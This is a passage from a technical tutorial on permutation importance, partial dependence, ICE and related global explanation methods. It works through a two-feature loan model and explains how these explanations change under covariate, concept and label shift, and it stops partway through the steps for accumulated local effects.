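# Feature importance, partial dependence and surrogate models, and why their explanations degrade after deployment

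## What a global explanation is computed from

A global explanation describes how a predictive model behaves over a whole population, while a local explanation accounts for a single prediction. The standard tools for global explanation are permutation importance, partial dependence plots and surrogate models. Permutation importance measures how much a model's error rises when an analyst shuffles the values of one input among the cases. Partial dependence plots show the average prediction when one input is set to each of its values. Surrogate models are simple models, often small decision trees, fitted to the predictions of a complex one. All three tools rely on running the model on data and recording its predictions, not on examining its internal structure, so they work equally well on a random forest or a neural network. Both the data and the model can change once an organisation puts the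 model to use, so an explanation computed at launch can later become wrong.

The model is a function f. It takes the values of several features (input variables such as income or age), written X, and returns a prediction of an outcome Y, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Training adjusts the parameters of f to fit past cases with known outcomes. A loss function L scores each prediction against the actual outcome. Under squared loss, a predicted default probability of 0.1 gives a loss of (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 if the borrower defaults and 0.1² = 0.01 if she repays. The model's error usually means its expected loss over a population, E[L(Y, f(X))].

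With a linear regression, an analyst can read the role of each feature off the coefficients. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) points out that complex non-linear models often have no parameters that a person could read in this way. Analysts therefore want explanations that don't depend on reading a model's parameters. Some explanations describe a feature's effect, meaning the direction and size of the change in a prediction when the feature changes. Others describe a feature's importance, often as its contribution to the model's accuracy.

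Banks have to defend lending models to people who did not build them. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. It mentions interpretability measures as a practical way to check some models whose theoretical construction is hard to evaluate, and it describes continued monitoring as clients, products and markets change. The guidance is not binding and excludes generative AI, but it covers the ordinary predictive models for which analysts use these tools.

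Insurers also have to worry that an opaque pricing model may undercharge for some risk without anyone noticing. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) report in *Managing explanations* that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors raises this concern, along with the danger that unlawful discrimination stays hidden. One option in the association's guidance is to allow complex systems only alongside explanation tools, though the association acknowledges that these tools have limitations.

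In medicine, the audience is often a clinician. *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT)* describes models that estimate the probability of surgery from a patient's clinical features. The features are familiar, but each model sums the results of many shallow decision trees, and nobody can follow that sum by eye. Partial dependence plots summarize each feature's effect as an average over all patients, which hides differences between them. For example, restricted ankle motion may be a reason to lengthen the calf muscle, but its weight may vary with the patient's age. In the systematic review *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which covers biomedical imaging and sensing, the plots appear in 6 of 44 prediction applications.

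### The model, the data and the world

Someone who asks which features matter may want to know what the model does, what information the data contain about the outcome, or what causes the outcome in the world. A correct answer to one of these questions can be a wrong answer to another.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses two cases to distinguish explaining a model from explaining the data. In the first, a bank refuses a loan and the applicant asks what she would have to change. The answer depends on the bank's model, so changing a feature that the model ignores cannot help her, however strongly that feature correlates with default. In the second, a cancer biologist has fitted a model to data on gene expression and drug response. She cares little about that particular model, since many others might fit the data equally well. If two genes carry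 the same information about the response, she wants to know about both, even if the model uses only one.

In a simulation, Molnar and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model on 20 random features to predict an unrelated target. Because the training set was small, the model fitted chance patterns. A measure based on the model's predictions identified all the features it used. Permutation importance on fresh test data showed every feature as irrelevant, because none of them helped the model predict. Both results are correct, because the model relies on these features even though they hold no information about the target.

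A feature can be informative about an outcome in different ways. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. She may want to know whether one biomarker helps predict a disease on its own, whether it adds anything once she has all the others, or whether some chosen group of the others could replace it. The answers can easily differ. If the outcome is whether two fair coin tosses differ, neither toss alone helps predict it, but both together determine it. A slightly noisy copy of a useful feature is informative alone but adds nothing once the original is available. According to the guide, no importance score can give insight into more than one of these kinds of association at the same time.

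Global explanations are even further from describing causes. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated the customers of a subscription product and trained a model to predict who would renew. Its predictions rose with the number of bugs a customer had reported. This pattern was correct for prediction, since customers who need the product use it more, report more bugs and renew more often. But the team knew the true effects in the simulation: reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one made renewal less likely. A finance department could use this model to forecast revenue, but an engineering department that read the pattern as causal would wrongly conclude that adding bugs increases renewals.

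Molnar and colleagues allow a causal reading of a partial dependence plot if the model performs well and the remaining features form a valid adjustment set. A set is valid if holding its features fixed removes the non-causal links between the plotted feature and the outcome but keeps the causal ones. Judging whether a set is valid requires assumptions about how the data were generated, which explanation tools cannot supply.

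### Two inputs: a model and reference data

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, write an explanation as g(·; f, p_X), where f is the model and p_X is the distribution of the features. The explanation therefore depends on the feature distribution as well as the model, although people often speak of "the explanation of the model" as if f were the only input. In practice, analysts don't have p_X, so they use a finite table of cases in its place, called the reference data.

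Some software makes the pairing of model and data explicit. *Model Interpretation*, by Dandl, Biecek and colleagues, explains a credit model with a package called iml, in which the analyst first builds an object that holds both the trained model and a set of applicants. Every later explanation is computed from that object, so the same model can yield a different explanation if the object holds different applicants.

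The tools need different reference data. Permutation importance compares predictions with outcomes, so it needs known outcomes, and Dandl and colleagues recommend using test data that played no part in training. Dependence plots and surrogates use only the model's predictions, so they need the features but not the outcomes. A lender can therefore redraw a dependence plot from last week's applications, but must wait to see who defaults before recomputing an importance score.

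### A loan model with two features

Take a lender whose model has two yes/no features. A = 1 means that the applicant uses an overdraft, and B = 1 means that the applicant's income varies. The model returns a probability of default:

- f(0,0) = f(0,1) = 0.1
- f(1,0) = 0.2
- f(1,1) = 0.8

Variable income adds 0.6 to the prediction if the applicant also uses an overdraft, and otherwise has no effect. Statisticians call it an interaction when one feature's effect depends on another feature.

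At launch P(A=1) = 0.2 and P(B=1) = 0.1, and the two features are independent, so that knowing one says nothing about the other. Outcomes follow the model's probabilities exactly. Per 1,000 applicants, that gives:

| A (overdraft) | B (variable income) | Applicants | f(A,B) | Defaults | Repayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 720 | 0.1 | 72 | 648 |
| 0 | 1 | 80 | 0.1 | 8 | 72 |
| 1 | 0 | 180 | 0.2 | 36 | 144 |
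| 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.8 | 16 | 4 |
| All | All | 1,000 | | 132 | 868 |

The joint distribution of the features is the share of applicants with each combination of values; 2% have both an overdraft and a variable income. The marginal distribution of a feature describes that feature alone; 180 + 20 = 200 applicants use an overdraft, which is 20%. A conditional distribution describes only one group. Among the 200 overdraft users, 20 have a variable income, or 10%, which matches the share among all applicants because the two features are independent. The marginal default rate, usually called the base rate, is 13.2%, while the default rate conditional on having both features is 80%.

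No model using only A and B could give better probabilities at launch, but 72 applicants in the top row default despite a predicted probability of 0.1. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also treats the outcome at each x as a draw from a conditional distribution, not a fixed function of x. This allows for noisy records and unmeasured influences.

### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of features and outcome factors in two ways:

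P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses this identity to sort changes by the factor that moves.

In a covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. If the lender starts advertising to freelancers, more applicants will have variable incomes, but an applicant with given values of A and B may be just as risky as before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night.

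In a concept shift, which many sources call concept drift, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. For example, the same mix of people applies for loans, but those who use an overdraft default more often after overdraft charges rise. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* rates this as perhaps the hardest of the shifts to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what a predictive model estimates.

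Under label shift, the base rate P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) illustrates this with disease prevention, which lowers the probability of infection without changing how the disease presents in people who still fall ill. The assumption suits problems in which the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. It fits loans less naturally, because the features come before the default, but the loan table is still useful for showing what the assumption implies.

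Suppose the default rate doubles to 26.4%, while defaulters and repayers each keep their old mix of features. Among 1,000 applicants, 72/132 of the 264 defaulters, or 144 people, have neither feature, as do 648/868 of the 736 repayers, or about 549 people. The default rate in this group is now 144/693, or about 0.21, but the model still predicts 0.1. The group's share of all applicants also falls, from 72% to 69%. A label shift therefore generally changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), and someone who monitors only the features could mistake it for a mild covariate shift.

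### Frozen and retrained models

A frozen model is one whose parameters nobody updates after deployment. Its function f stays the same, so any change in a recomputed explanation must come from the reference data or from chance in the computation. Retraining replaces f with a new function. Baniecki and colleagues distinguish new data with the old model, a new model with the old reference data, and a new model with new data. A lender that retrains every quarter and draws a new plot each time will naturally use the third combination, which is the hardest to interpret because both the model and the data have changed. To separate the two effects, the lender has to run the old model on the new data or the new model on the old data.

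Retraining can change an explanation even when the population has not changed. Training data are a random sample, so the trained model is also a random quantity, as Molnar and colleagues stress. An analyst who wants to describe the modelling process rather than one fitted model has to fit the model several times and explain each fit.

### Shapley values

Monitoring tools for deployed models often report Shapley values, which explain single predictions. In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's payout among its players. Here they divide the gap between one case's prediction and the average prediction among the features. The calculation starts with no features known, reveals them one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction changes when feature i is revealed. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all M! orders of M features, φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) −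 v(S_R)], where S_R is the set of features revealed before i in order R, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The interventional version of v fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the conditional version accounts for the dependence between them. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), this is often the most consequential modelling choice in the method. When Chen and colleagues reset loan applicants' features to their averages, one by one in order of Shapley value, the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more than the conditional ranking did. In their gene-expression test, where a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking recovered more of the true genes. Averaging the absolute Shapley values over many cases gives a global ranking of features.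 The values also depend on the reference data. In a linear model, the interventional value is φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient, xᵢ the applicant's value and μᵢ the mean in the reference data. If average income in the reference data rises, the Shapley value of an applicant's income changes even though her income and the model stay the same.

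## Permutation importance

To find the permutation importance of overdraft use, an analyst shuffles the overdraft column of the loan table. The table still has 200 overdraft users among 1,000 applicants, but many applicants now have the wrong overdraft value. If the model relies on that column to predict defaults, its error rises, and the size of the rise is the score. *Prediction of airport on-time performance* (2026) points out that the score shows only the strength of an association, not its direction. An analyst who wants to know whether an overdraft raises or lowers the predicted risk needs another tool, such as a partial dependence plot.

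### From random forests to any model

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the measure for models that combine the votes of many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, which leaves out about a third of the cases. Breiman used these "out-of-bag" cases as a test set. For each tree, he shuffled one feature's values among the out-of-bag cases, ran the cases down the tree and recorded its votes. The feature's importance was the percentage increase in the forest's misclassification rate.

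In one of Breiman's examples, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. When he trained a forest on that issue alone, its error was 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and Cutler decided in 2003 that misclassification was too volatile as a loss when there are many features. They recommended replacing it with the margin, which is the predicted probability of the true class minus the highest predicted probability of any other class.

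Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) extended the idea to any predictive model in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They shuffle the inputs to the finished model rather than to each tree inside it, so the method works without access to the model's structure. They call the result "model reliance" because it describes how much one model's accuracy depends on a feature.

### The algorithm

The analyst needs a trained model f, a table of cases with known outcomes and a loss function L. To score feature j, she follows these steps:

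1. Compute the model's average loss on the table as it stands. Call it e_orig.
2. Shuffle column j and leave all other columns, including the outcomes, in place.
3. Run the same model on the altered table and compute the average loss again. Call it e_switch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles and average the results.
5. Compare the errors, either as a difference, e_switch − e_orig, or as a ratio, e_switch / e_orig.

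A difference of 0, or a ratio of 1, means that the shuffle did not affect the error. Shuffling can even lower the error, for instance if the model has the direction of a relationship wrong. Software packages differ in whether they report the difference or the ratio. The iml package, which Dandl and colleagues use for their credit model, reports the ratio by default. Shuffling applicants' checking account status multiplied that model's classification error by about 1.18.

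A single shuffle is one random draw, so the score varies from run to run. The iml package makes five shuffles by default, and Dandl and colleagues raise this to 100 to get useful error bars. Fisher and colleagues avoid the random draw by averaging the loss over all n(n − 1) combinations of one case's outcome and other features with another case's value of feature j. With 1,000 applicants, that takes 999,000 predictions. A version that needs fewer predictions splits the sample into two halves and swaps the values of feature j between them.

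The analyst also has to choose between training data and held-out data, which can give very different scores. If a model has fitted chance patterns in its training data, shuffling any feature involved in those patterns raises the training error, even if the feature is pure noise. On held-out data, a noise feature scores close to zero, as in the simulation with 20 random features. Fisher and colleagues prove that training data also works if the class of possible models is simple enough relative to the sample size, because the estimated reliance is then close to the true value for every model in the class at once. Few analysts can check that condition for a large neural network, so held-out data is the safer default.

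### The loan model at launch

With squared loss, the lender can work out both scores by hand. The launch model predicts the true default probability p in every row of the table, and a yes/no outcome with probability p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The original error is therefore

e_orig = 0.72 × 0.09 + 0.08 × 0.09 + 0.18 × 0.16 + 0.02 × 0.16 = 0.104

Now shuffle A and write A′ for the value that an applicant receives. Her outcome still follows f(A,B), but the model predicts f(A′,B). Her expected squared error is the old error plus the squared gap between the two predictions. The cross term disappears because, for given features, outcomes fall above and below the true probability in a way that averages to zero. This gives

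e_switch − e_orig = E[(f(A,B) − f(A′,B))²]

So for a model whose predictions equal the true probabilities, permutation importance under squared loss is the mean squared change in the prediction.

An applicant's value of A changes if she uses an overdraft and receives a 0, or if she doesn't and receives a 1. The probability of a change is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, or 320 of the 1,000 applicants on average. Of these, 288 have a steady income, and their predictions move by 0.1 (between 0.1 and 0.2). The other 32 have a variable income, and their predictions move by 0.7 (between 0.1 and 0.8).

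Importance of A = (288 × 0.1² + 32 × 0.7²) / 1,000 = (2.88 + 15.68) / 1,000 = **0.01856**

Shuffling B changes its value for 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 of applicants, or 180 people. The prediction stays at 0.1 for the 144 without an overdraft and changes by 0.6 for the 36 with one.

Importance of B = (36 × 0.6²) / 1,000 = 12.96 / 1,000 = **0.01296**

As ratios, the scores are 0.12256 / 0.104 = 1.18 for A and 0.11696 / 0.104 = 1.12 for B. The lender would report that overdraft use matters somewhat more than variable income. But the scores depend on who applies, because 0.32, 0.18 and the group sizes of 288, 32 and 36 come from the applicants, not the model.

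### Other measures called "feature importance"

Several other measures go by the same name, and they can rank the same features differently.

**Impurity importance** applies only to models built from trees. Each split in a tree divides the training cases into groups with more similar outcomes. A feature's importance is the total reduction in error (or in another measure of how mixed the outcomes are) from all splits that use it. Suppose the lender fits a small tree to the launch data. A constant prediction of 0.132 has an error of 0.1146. Splitting on A lowers it to 0.1105, and splitting the overdraft users on B lowers it further to 0.1040. The tree splits on A first because a first split on B would reduce the error less. A's importance is therefore 0.0041 and B's is 0.0065, the reverse of the permutation ranking. The ranking reverses because A and B interact, and the measure assigns the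 whole benefit of combining them to whichever one the tree uses second.

Impurity importance also favours features with many values, because they offer many possible splits, and with enough splits some will separate the training outcomes by luck. In DataScience+'s *Random forest variable importance in R*, a column of random noise with 50 categories ranked second by impurity importance in all eight repetitions of a test. Permutation importance on out-of-bag cases ranked all four noise columns below the five real predictors. A blog post from HWR Berlin, a business school, shows the same error when predicting survival on the Titanic. The passenger's ID number ranked second by impurity importance, but permutation importance on out-of-bag cases showed it was irrelevant.

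**Refitting**, also called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), removes the feature from the data, trains a second model without it and compares the errors. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines LOCO as the average of L(f₋ⱼ(x₋ⱼ), y) − L(f(x), y) over a test set, where f₋ⱼ is the model trained without feature j. Without A, the lender's best model predicts 0.12 for a steady income and 0.24 for a variable one, and the error rises by 0.00928. Without B, it rises by 0.00648. Both increases are exactly half the permutation scores. They are smaller because the refitted model can learn the best average prediction without the missing feature, whereas permutation makes the original model use wrong values for it. The exact factor of two depends on squared loss, independent features and a model that predicts the true probabilities.

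Fisher and colleagues object that refitting compares two models and so does not measure how much either one relies on the feature. Ewald and colleagues compare refitting with permutation importance on a random forest that predicts daily bike rentals. Both put temperature, season, humidity and days since the start of data collection among the top six features, but in a different order. Refitting measures only the information that the other features lack, while permutation importance can also be high for a feature that shares its information with others.

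**Conditional permutation** keeps the original model but shuffles a feature only among cases with similar values of the other features. *xplainfi* (2026) credits the idea to Strobl and colleagues. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model predicting promotions from age and wealth. Since older people tend to be wealthier, an analyst may want to know how much the model relies on information in wealth that age doesn't supply. With few categories, she can swap wealth values between people of the same age. With continuous features, exact matches are rare, so *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes predicting the feature from the others, shuffling the prediction errors among the cases, and adding them back to the predictions. Molnar (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposes computing the scores within subgroups of the data. In the loan table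 the features are independent, so conditional and ordinary permutation give the same scores.

**The mean absolute SHAP value** is the average size of a feature's Shapley values over all cases. In the four rows of the loan table, from top to bottom, the Shapley values are −0.026, −0.086, 0.104 and 0.344 for A, and −0.006, 0.054, −0.036 and 0.324 for B. Weighting their sizes by the share of applicants in each row gives averages of 0.0512 for A and 0.0216 for B. By this measure A is 2.4 times as important as B, compared with 1.4 times by permutation importance. The ratio is smaller for permutation importance because it squares changes, which gives more weight to B's large effect on few applicants.

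**SAGE** (Shapley additive global importance) uses the same averaging over orders, but it divides up the model's accuracy instead of a prediction. Starting from a constant prediction, the analyst reveals the features one at a time and records how much the error falls. Revealing A first lowers the error by 0.0041, and revealing it after B lowers it by 0.0093, so A's score is the average, 0.0067. B's is 0.0039. The two scores add up to the whole reduction in error, from 0.1146 to 0.1040. Permutation scores aren't guaranteed to add up this way. Ideally, SAGE fills in the hidden features by sampling from their distribution given the known ones, but *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) notes that doing this exactly is intractable and that software usually shuffles the values instead.

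| Measure | Outcomes it uses | A (overdraft) | B (variable income) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | reference data | 0.01856 | 0.01296 |
| Conditional permutation | reference data | 0.01856 | 0.01296 |
| Impurity, in the small tree | training data only | 0.00410 | 0.00648 |
| Refitting without the feature | training and test data | 0.00928 | 0.00648 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | none | 0.05120 | 0.02160 |
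| SAGE | reference data | 0.00669 | 0.00389 |

How each score reacts to change depends on whether it uses outcomes. If the lender's applicants stay the same but begin to default for different reasons, the mean absolute SHAP value of a frozen model stays the same, because it is calculated only from the model and the applicants' features. Permutation importance and SAGE can reflect the change, but only after the lender knows who defaulted. Impurity importance is calculated from the training data, so it never changes for a frozen model. Refitting on recent data captures the new relationship, but the resulting scores describe the newly trained models, not the one in use.

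### Interactions, copies and wrong models

Some features help only in combination with others. For example, if the outcome is whether two coin tosses differ, shuffling one toss makes half of a perfect model's predictions wrong, so that toss has an importance of 0.5 under squared loss. Permutation importance therefore detects features that work only through an interaction, but it counts the interaction twice. Each toss scores 0.5, although shuffling both at once raises the error by no more than 0.5. The ratio of shuffled error to original error is undefined here because the original error is zero.

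Fisher and colleagues derive a formula for yes/no features that separates the two sources of importance. It reduces to 2 Var(X) × (average effect² + variance of the effect) if the model predicts the true average outcome and the two features are independent, as they are in the loan table. The effect of an overdraft is 0.1 for nine applicants in ten and 0.7 for the rest. Its average is 0.16 and its variance is 0.0324, so the importance of A is 0.32 × (0.0256 + 0.0324) = 0.01856, as before. More than half of that comes from the difference in effect between the income groups. For B the formula gives 0.18 × (0.0144 + 0.0576), and 80% of the importance comes from the variance. A feature could have an average effect of zero and still be important if it raised the risk for some people and lowered it for others.

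Duplicated features are harder to interpret. Suppose the lender's database stores overdraft use in two identical columns, A₁ and A₂, and the model gives weight w to the first and 1 − w to the second. Any choice of w produces the same predictions for all real applicants. But shuffling A₁ alone moves the prediction by only w times as much as before, so its importance is w² × 0.01856. With equal weights, each column scores 0.00464, a quarter of the original value, and overdraft use drops below variable income in the ranking. Refitting gives each column a score of zero, since the other can replace it. Shuffling the two columns together restores the original 0.01856, so an analyst who knows about the copy can treat the pair as one feature.

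Breiman described a similar problem in a forest that predicted diabetes. Feature 2 had the highest importance and feature 8 the second highest. A forest that used only feature 2 had an error of 29.7%, and adding feature 8 lowered it only to 29.4%, because the two carry some of the same information. Adding feature 6, which ranked third, instead of feature 8 lowered the error to 26.4%. Anyone who had used the ranking to choose two features to collect would have chosen the wrong pair. Features that partly duplicate others are common in scientific data. In gamma-ray astronomy, for example, *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes a density feature that researchers calculate from the size, width and length of the same image.

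Permutation importance can also make useless features look important when they are nearly identical. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model on simulated data in which two such features, x₁ and x₂, had no relation to the outcome. The model learned the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which is almost zero for every unshuffled case. Shuffling either feature alone pairs values of x₁ and x₂ that never occur together, so the two halves of the term no longer cancel. The error then rises, and both features appear relevant. The model explained more than 99% of the variation in test data, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

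A bad model can also give a feature a high score. Suppose a lender's model ignores income and predicts a default probability of 0.1 without an overdraft and 0.9 with one. The true rate among overdraft users is 52 in 200, or 26%. This model has an error of 0.1924, much worse than the 0.1146 of a constant prediction. Shuffling A raises the error to 0.2334, so the importance of A is 0.041, more than twice its value for the correct model. The ratio is 1.21, close to the correct model's 1.18, because the bad model starts from a larger error. The shortcut from the launch calculation no longer works, because the mean squared change in prediction is 0.32 × 0.8² = 0.2048, five times the importance.

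Fisher and colleagues show that, for a linear model with independent features, permutation importance under squared loss is 2β Cov(X,Y), where β is the model's coefficient and Cov(X,Y) is the covariance of the feature with the outcome. A model that exaggerates a real association therefore gets a higher score, but if there is no association, the score is zero however large the coefficient is. Because the score combines the model's use of a feature with the feature's actual relation to the outcome, an analyst cannot separate the two from the score alone. She should at least report the model's error as well and compare it with the error of a constant prediction.

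### Model class reliance

Even an accurate model is usually one of many that predict about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. A feature that is important in one of these models may be unimportant in another, and retraining could easily produce a different model.

Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the full range of a feature's importance across models that perform well. The analyst chooses a reference model, a tolerance ε and a class of models, such as all linear models. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference model. Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature within this set. If even the highest value is low, the analyst can drop the feature with little increase in loss, whichever model in the set she uses. If the lowest value is high, every model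 in the set depends on the feature.

The range widens quickly in the loan example. Shrinking the effect of an overdraft in the launch model by a third, while keeping the average prediction in each income group, raises the error by 0.00928 / 9 = 0.00103, or about 1%. The importance of A falls by a third, to 0.0124. Exaggerating the effect by a third raises the error by the same amount and the importance to 0.0247. Within this tolerance of about 1%, the highest importance of A is therefore twice the lowest, and few lenders would notice such a small difference in accuracy.

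Whether a feature is indispensable depends on the tolerance, ε. Ignoring A raises error by 8.9% and ignoring B raises it by 6.2%, so at a tolerance of 5% every model in the set relies on both. At 10%, the set includes some models that ignore A and others that ignore B, but none that ignore both, because that raises error by 10.2%. Choosing ε means judging how much accuracy the lender would give up, and a reported range of importance means little without it. Duplicated columns widen the range much further. As w grows, the importance of A₁ grows with w² while the predictions for real applicants stay the same, so the range has no upper limit unless the model class restricts the weights.

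Finding the extremes requires a search through all good models. Fisher and colleagues give efficient procedures for linear models and some flexible extensions of them, but the computation remains unsolved for neural networks. They also tested the method by applying a class of straight-line models to simulated data whose true relationship was curved. Their intervals were two to four times as wide as those from an ordinary resampling method. The wider intervals covered the true reliance under moderate curvature, where the ordinary ones began to fail, but not under strong curvature.

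Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to judge the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They could not examine the model, but they had its scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They searched a flexible class of models that predict the score from age, number of prior offences, type of charge, race and sex, and calculated how much the accurate ones could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or their proxies. Nobody outside the company can check that assumption. Because the models predict the score rather than reoffending, the analysis also doesn't show whether the score is accurate or fair.

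## Partial dependence plots and their variants

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies, so unlike permutation importance, it also shows the direction of the feature's effect. Friedman (2001) introduced the plot in *Greedy function approximation*, along with gradient boosting, a method that builds a model from many small decision trees.

### Friedman's definition

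Write x_S for a value of the plotted feature and X_C for all the other features. The partial dependence function is

f_S(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)]

The expectation runs over the marginal distribution of X_C, so it covers the other features as they occur in the whole population, not just among people who have the value x_S. With n cases in the reference data, the estimate is

f̂_S(x_S) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x_S, x_Cᵢ)

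To draw the curve, an analyst follows these steps:

1. Choose a grid of K values for the feature, such as 20 incomes between the lowest and the highest in the data.
2. Write the first value into the feature's column for every case and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the model on the altered table and average the predictions.
4. Repeat for each value on the grid and join the averages with a line.

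A yes/no feature needs a grid of only two values. If the lender sets A to 0 for all 1,000 applicants, the model predicts 0.1 for everyone. If it sets A to 1, the model predicts 0.2 for the 900 applicants with a steady income and 0.8 for the 100 with a variable one, for an average of 0.26. The same steps for B give the second row.

| Feature | Average prediction at 0 | Average prediction at 1 | Rise |
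|---|---|---|---|
| A (overdraft) | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| B (variable income) | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The rise is 0.1 + 0.6 × P(B=1) for A and 0.6 × P(A=1) for B, so both depend on who applies. At launch the plots also match the observed default rates, but only because the two features are independent. Those rates are 26% among overdraft users and 24% among people with a variable income.

### Individual curves

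The rise of 0.12 for B is an average of a 0.6 rise for the 200 people with an overdraft and no change for the other 800, so it doesn't describe any actual applicant. A model that added 0.12 for everyone would produce the same plot. Adding the two plots together is also misleading. Relative to the average prediction of 0.132, having an overdraft adds 0.128 and having a variable income adds 0.108, which suggests a risk of about 0.37 for an applicant with both, but the model predicts 0.8.

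Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve for each case instead of the average. The curve for case i shows f(x_S, x_Cᵢ) as x_S varies and the other features keep that case's values. The partial dependence curve is the average of all the ICE curves. For B, the lender would see 800 flat lines at 0.1 and 200 lines climbing from 0.2 to 0.8.

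A flat partial dependence plot is not enough reason to drop a feature, because opposite effects can cancel out in the average. In one simulation, Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 cases in which the outcome fell by 5 for each unit of a feature X₂ when a third feature was negative, and rose by 5 when it was not. The partial dependence plot of X₂ for a gradient boosting model was almost flat, but the ICE plot showed two distinct bundles of lines, one rising and one falling. In the coin-toss example, each toss has a permutation importance of 0.5, but its partial dependence plot is also flat, at 0.5.

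Two variants make differences between the curves easier to see. A centred ICE plot subtracts each curve's value at a chosen starting point, so all the curves begin at zero. A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve. If the feature does not interact with any other, the ICE curves are parallel and the derivative curves coincide, which cannot be seen from the average alone.

For a random forest that predicts Boston house prices, the average curve for home age sloped slightly downward. The derivative plot showed that age made almost no difference below about 60, but above that it raised some predictions and lowered others. Colouring the lines by the number of rooms suggested that home size explained the split. Predicted prices rose with age in areas with larger homes and fell in areas with smaller ones.

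### Regional effect plots

Colouring ICE curves by a second feature works when the analyst already suspects which feature matters, but with dozens of features she has to search for it. Regional methods divide the cases into groups whose ICE curves have similar shapes, then draw a separate partial dependence curve for each group.

*REPID* (2022) does this with a decision tree. The procedure shifts each ICE curve so that its mean is zero, then finds the split on another feature that most reduces the curves' total squared distance from their average. For B, the 800 flat curves become (0, 0) and the 200 rising ones become (−0.3, 0.3), with an average of (−0.06, 0.06). The sum of squared distances is 800 × 0.0072 + 200 × 0.1152 = 28.8. Splitting the applicants by overdraft use reduces this sum to zero because the curves within each group are identical. The lender gets two plots instead of one,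 with a rise of 0 for people without an overdraft and 0.6 for people with one.

An older method, VINE, clusters similar curves. According to *GRANITE* (2026), the tree has the advantage of producing regions people can interpret, such as "applicants with an overdraft". A cluster of curves does not come with a rule like this.

REPID searches for regions separately for each plotted feature, so an analyst with ten features may end up with ten different ways of dividing the same population. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) proposes GADGET, which looks for regions that reduce the interactions of several features at once and also works with other kinds of effect curve. A small change in the data can change a tree's splits. *REPID* acknowledges this but reports that its measure of interaction strength remained stable over repeated experiments, which does not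 guarantee that the region boundaries are stable. The paper also warns that an evenly spaced grid can cause problems if the plotted feature is highly skewed, and suggests placing the grid points at quantiles of the data.

### Accumulated local effects

When features are correlated, the average over everybody is no longer the obvious choice. Take a lender that counts the months an applicant spent overdrawn (x₁) and the bills she missed (x₂). Its model predicts the risk of default in percentage points as

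f(x₁, x₂) = 5 + 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₁x₂

The reference data contain four applicants, with (x₁, x₂) equal to (0, 1), (1, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3). People who are overdrawn for longer also miss more bills.

The simplest curve is the conditional average, the mean prediction among people who actually have a given value of x₁. The first two applicants average 0.5 months overdrawn and a prediction of 7.5, and the last two average 3.5 months and a prediction of 34.5, so the curve climbs 9 points per month. Most of that climb comes from missed bills, because people with more months overdrawn also missed more bills. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) compares this to the bias in a regression that omits a relevant variable.

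Partial dependence avoids the mixing by using the same set of missed-bill counts, which average 2 per person, at every value of x₁. The curve rises by 4 points per month, from 11 at 0 months to 19 at 2 months and 27 at 4 months. But to compute it, the analyst has to run the model on a person with four missed bills and no months overdrawn, a combination unlike any in the data.

Apley proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems. The calculation has five steps:

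1. **Bins.** Divide the range of the feature into K intervals, usually at quantiles so that each holds about the same number of cases. The example uses two bins, from 0 to 2 months and from 2 to 4.
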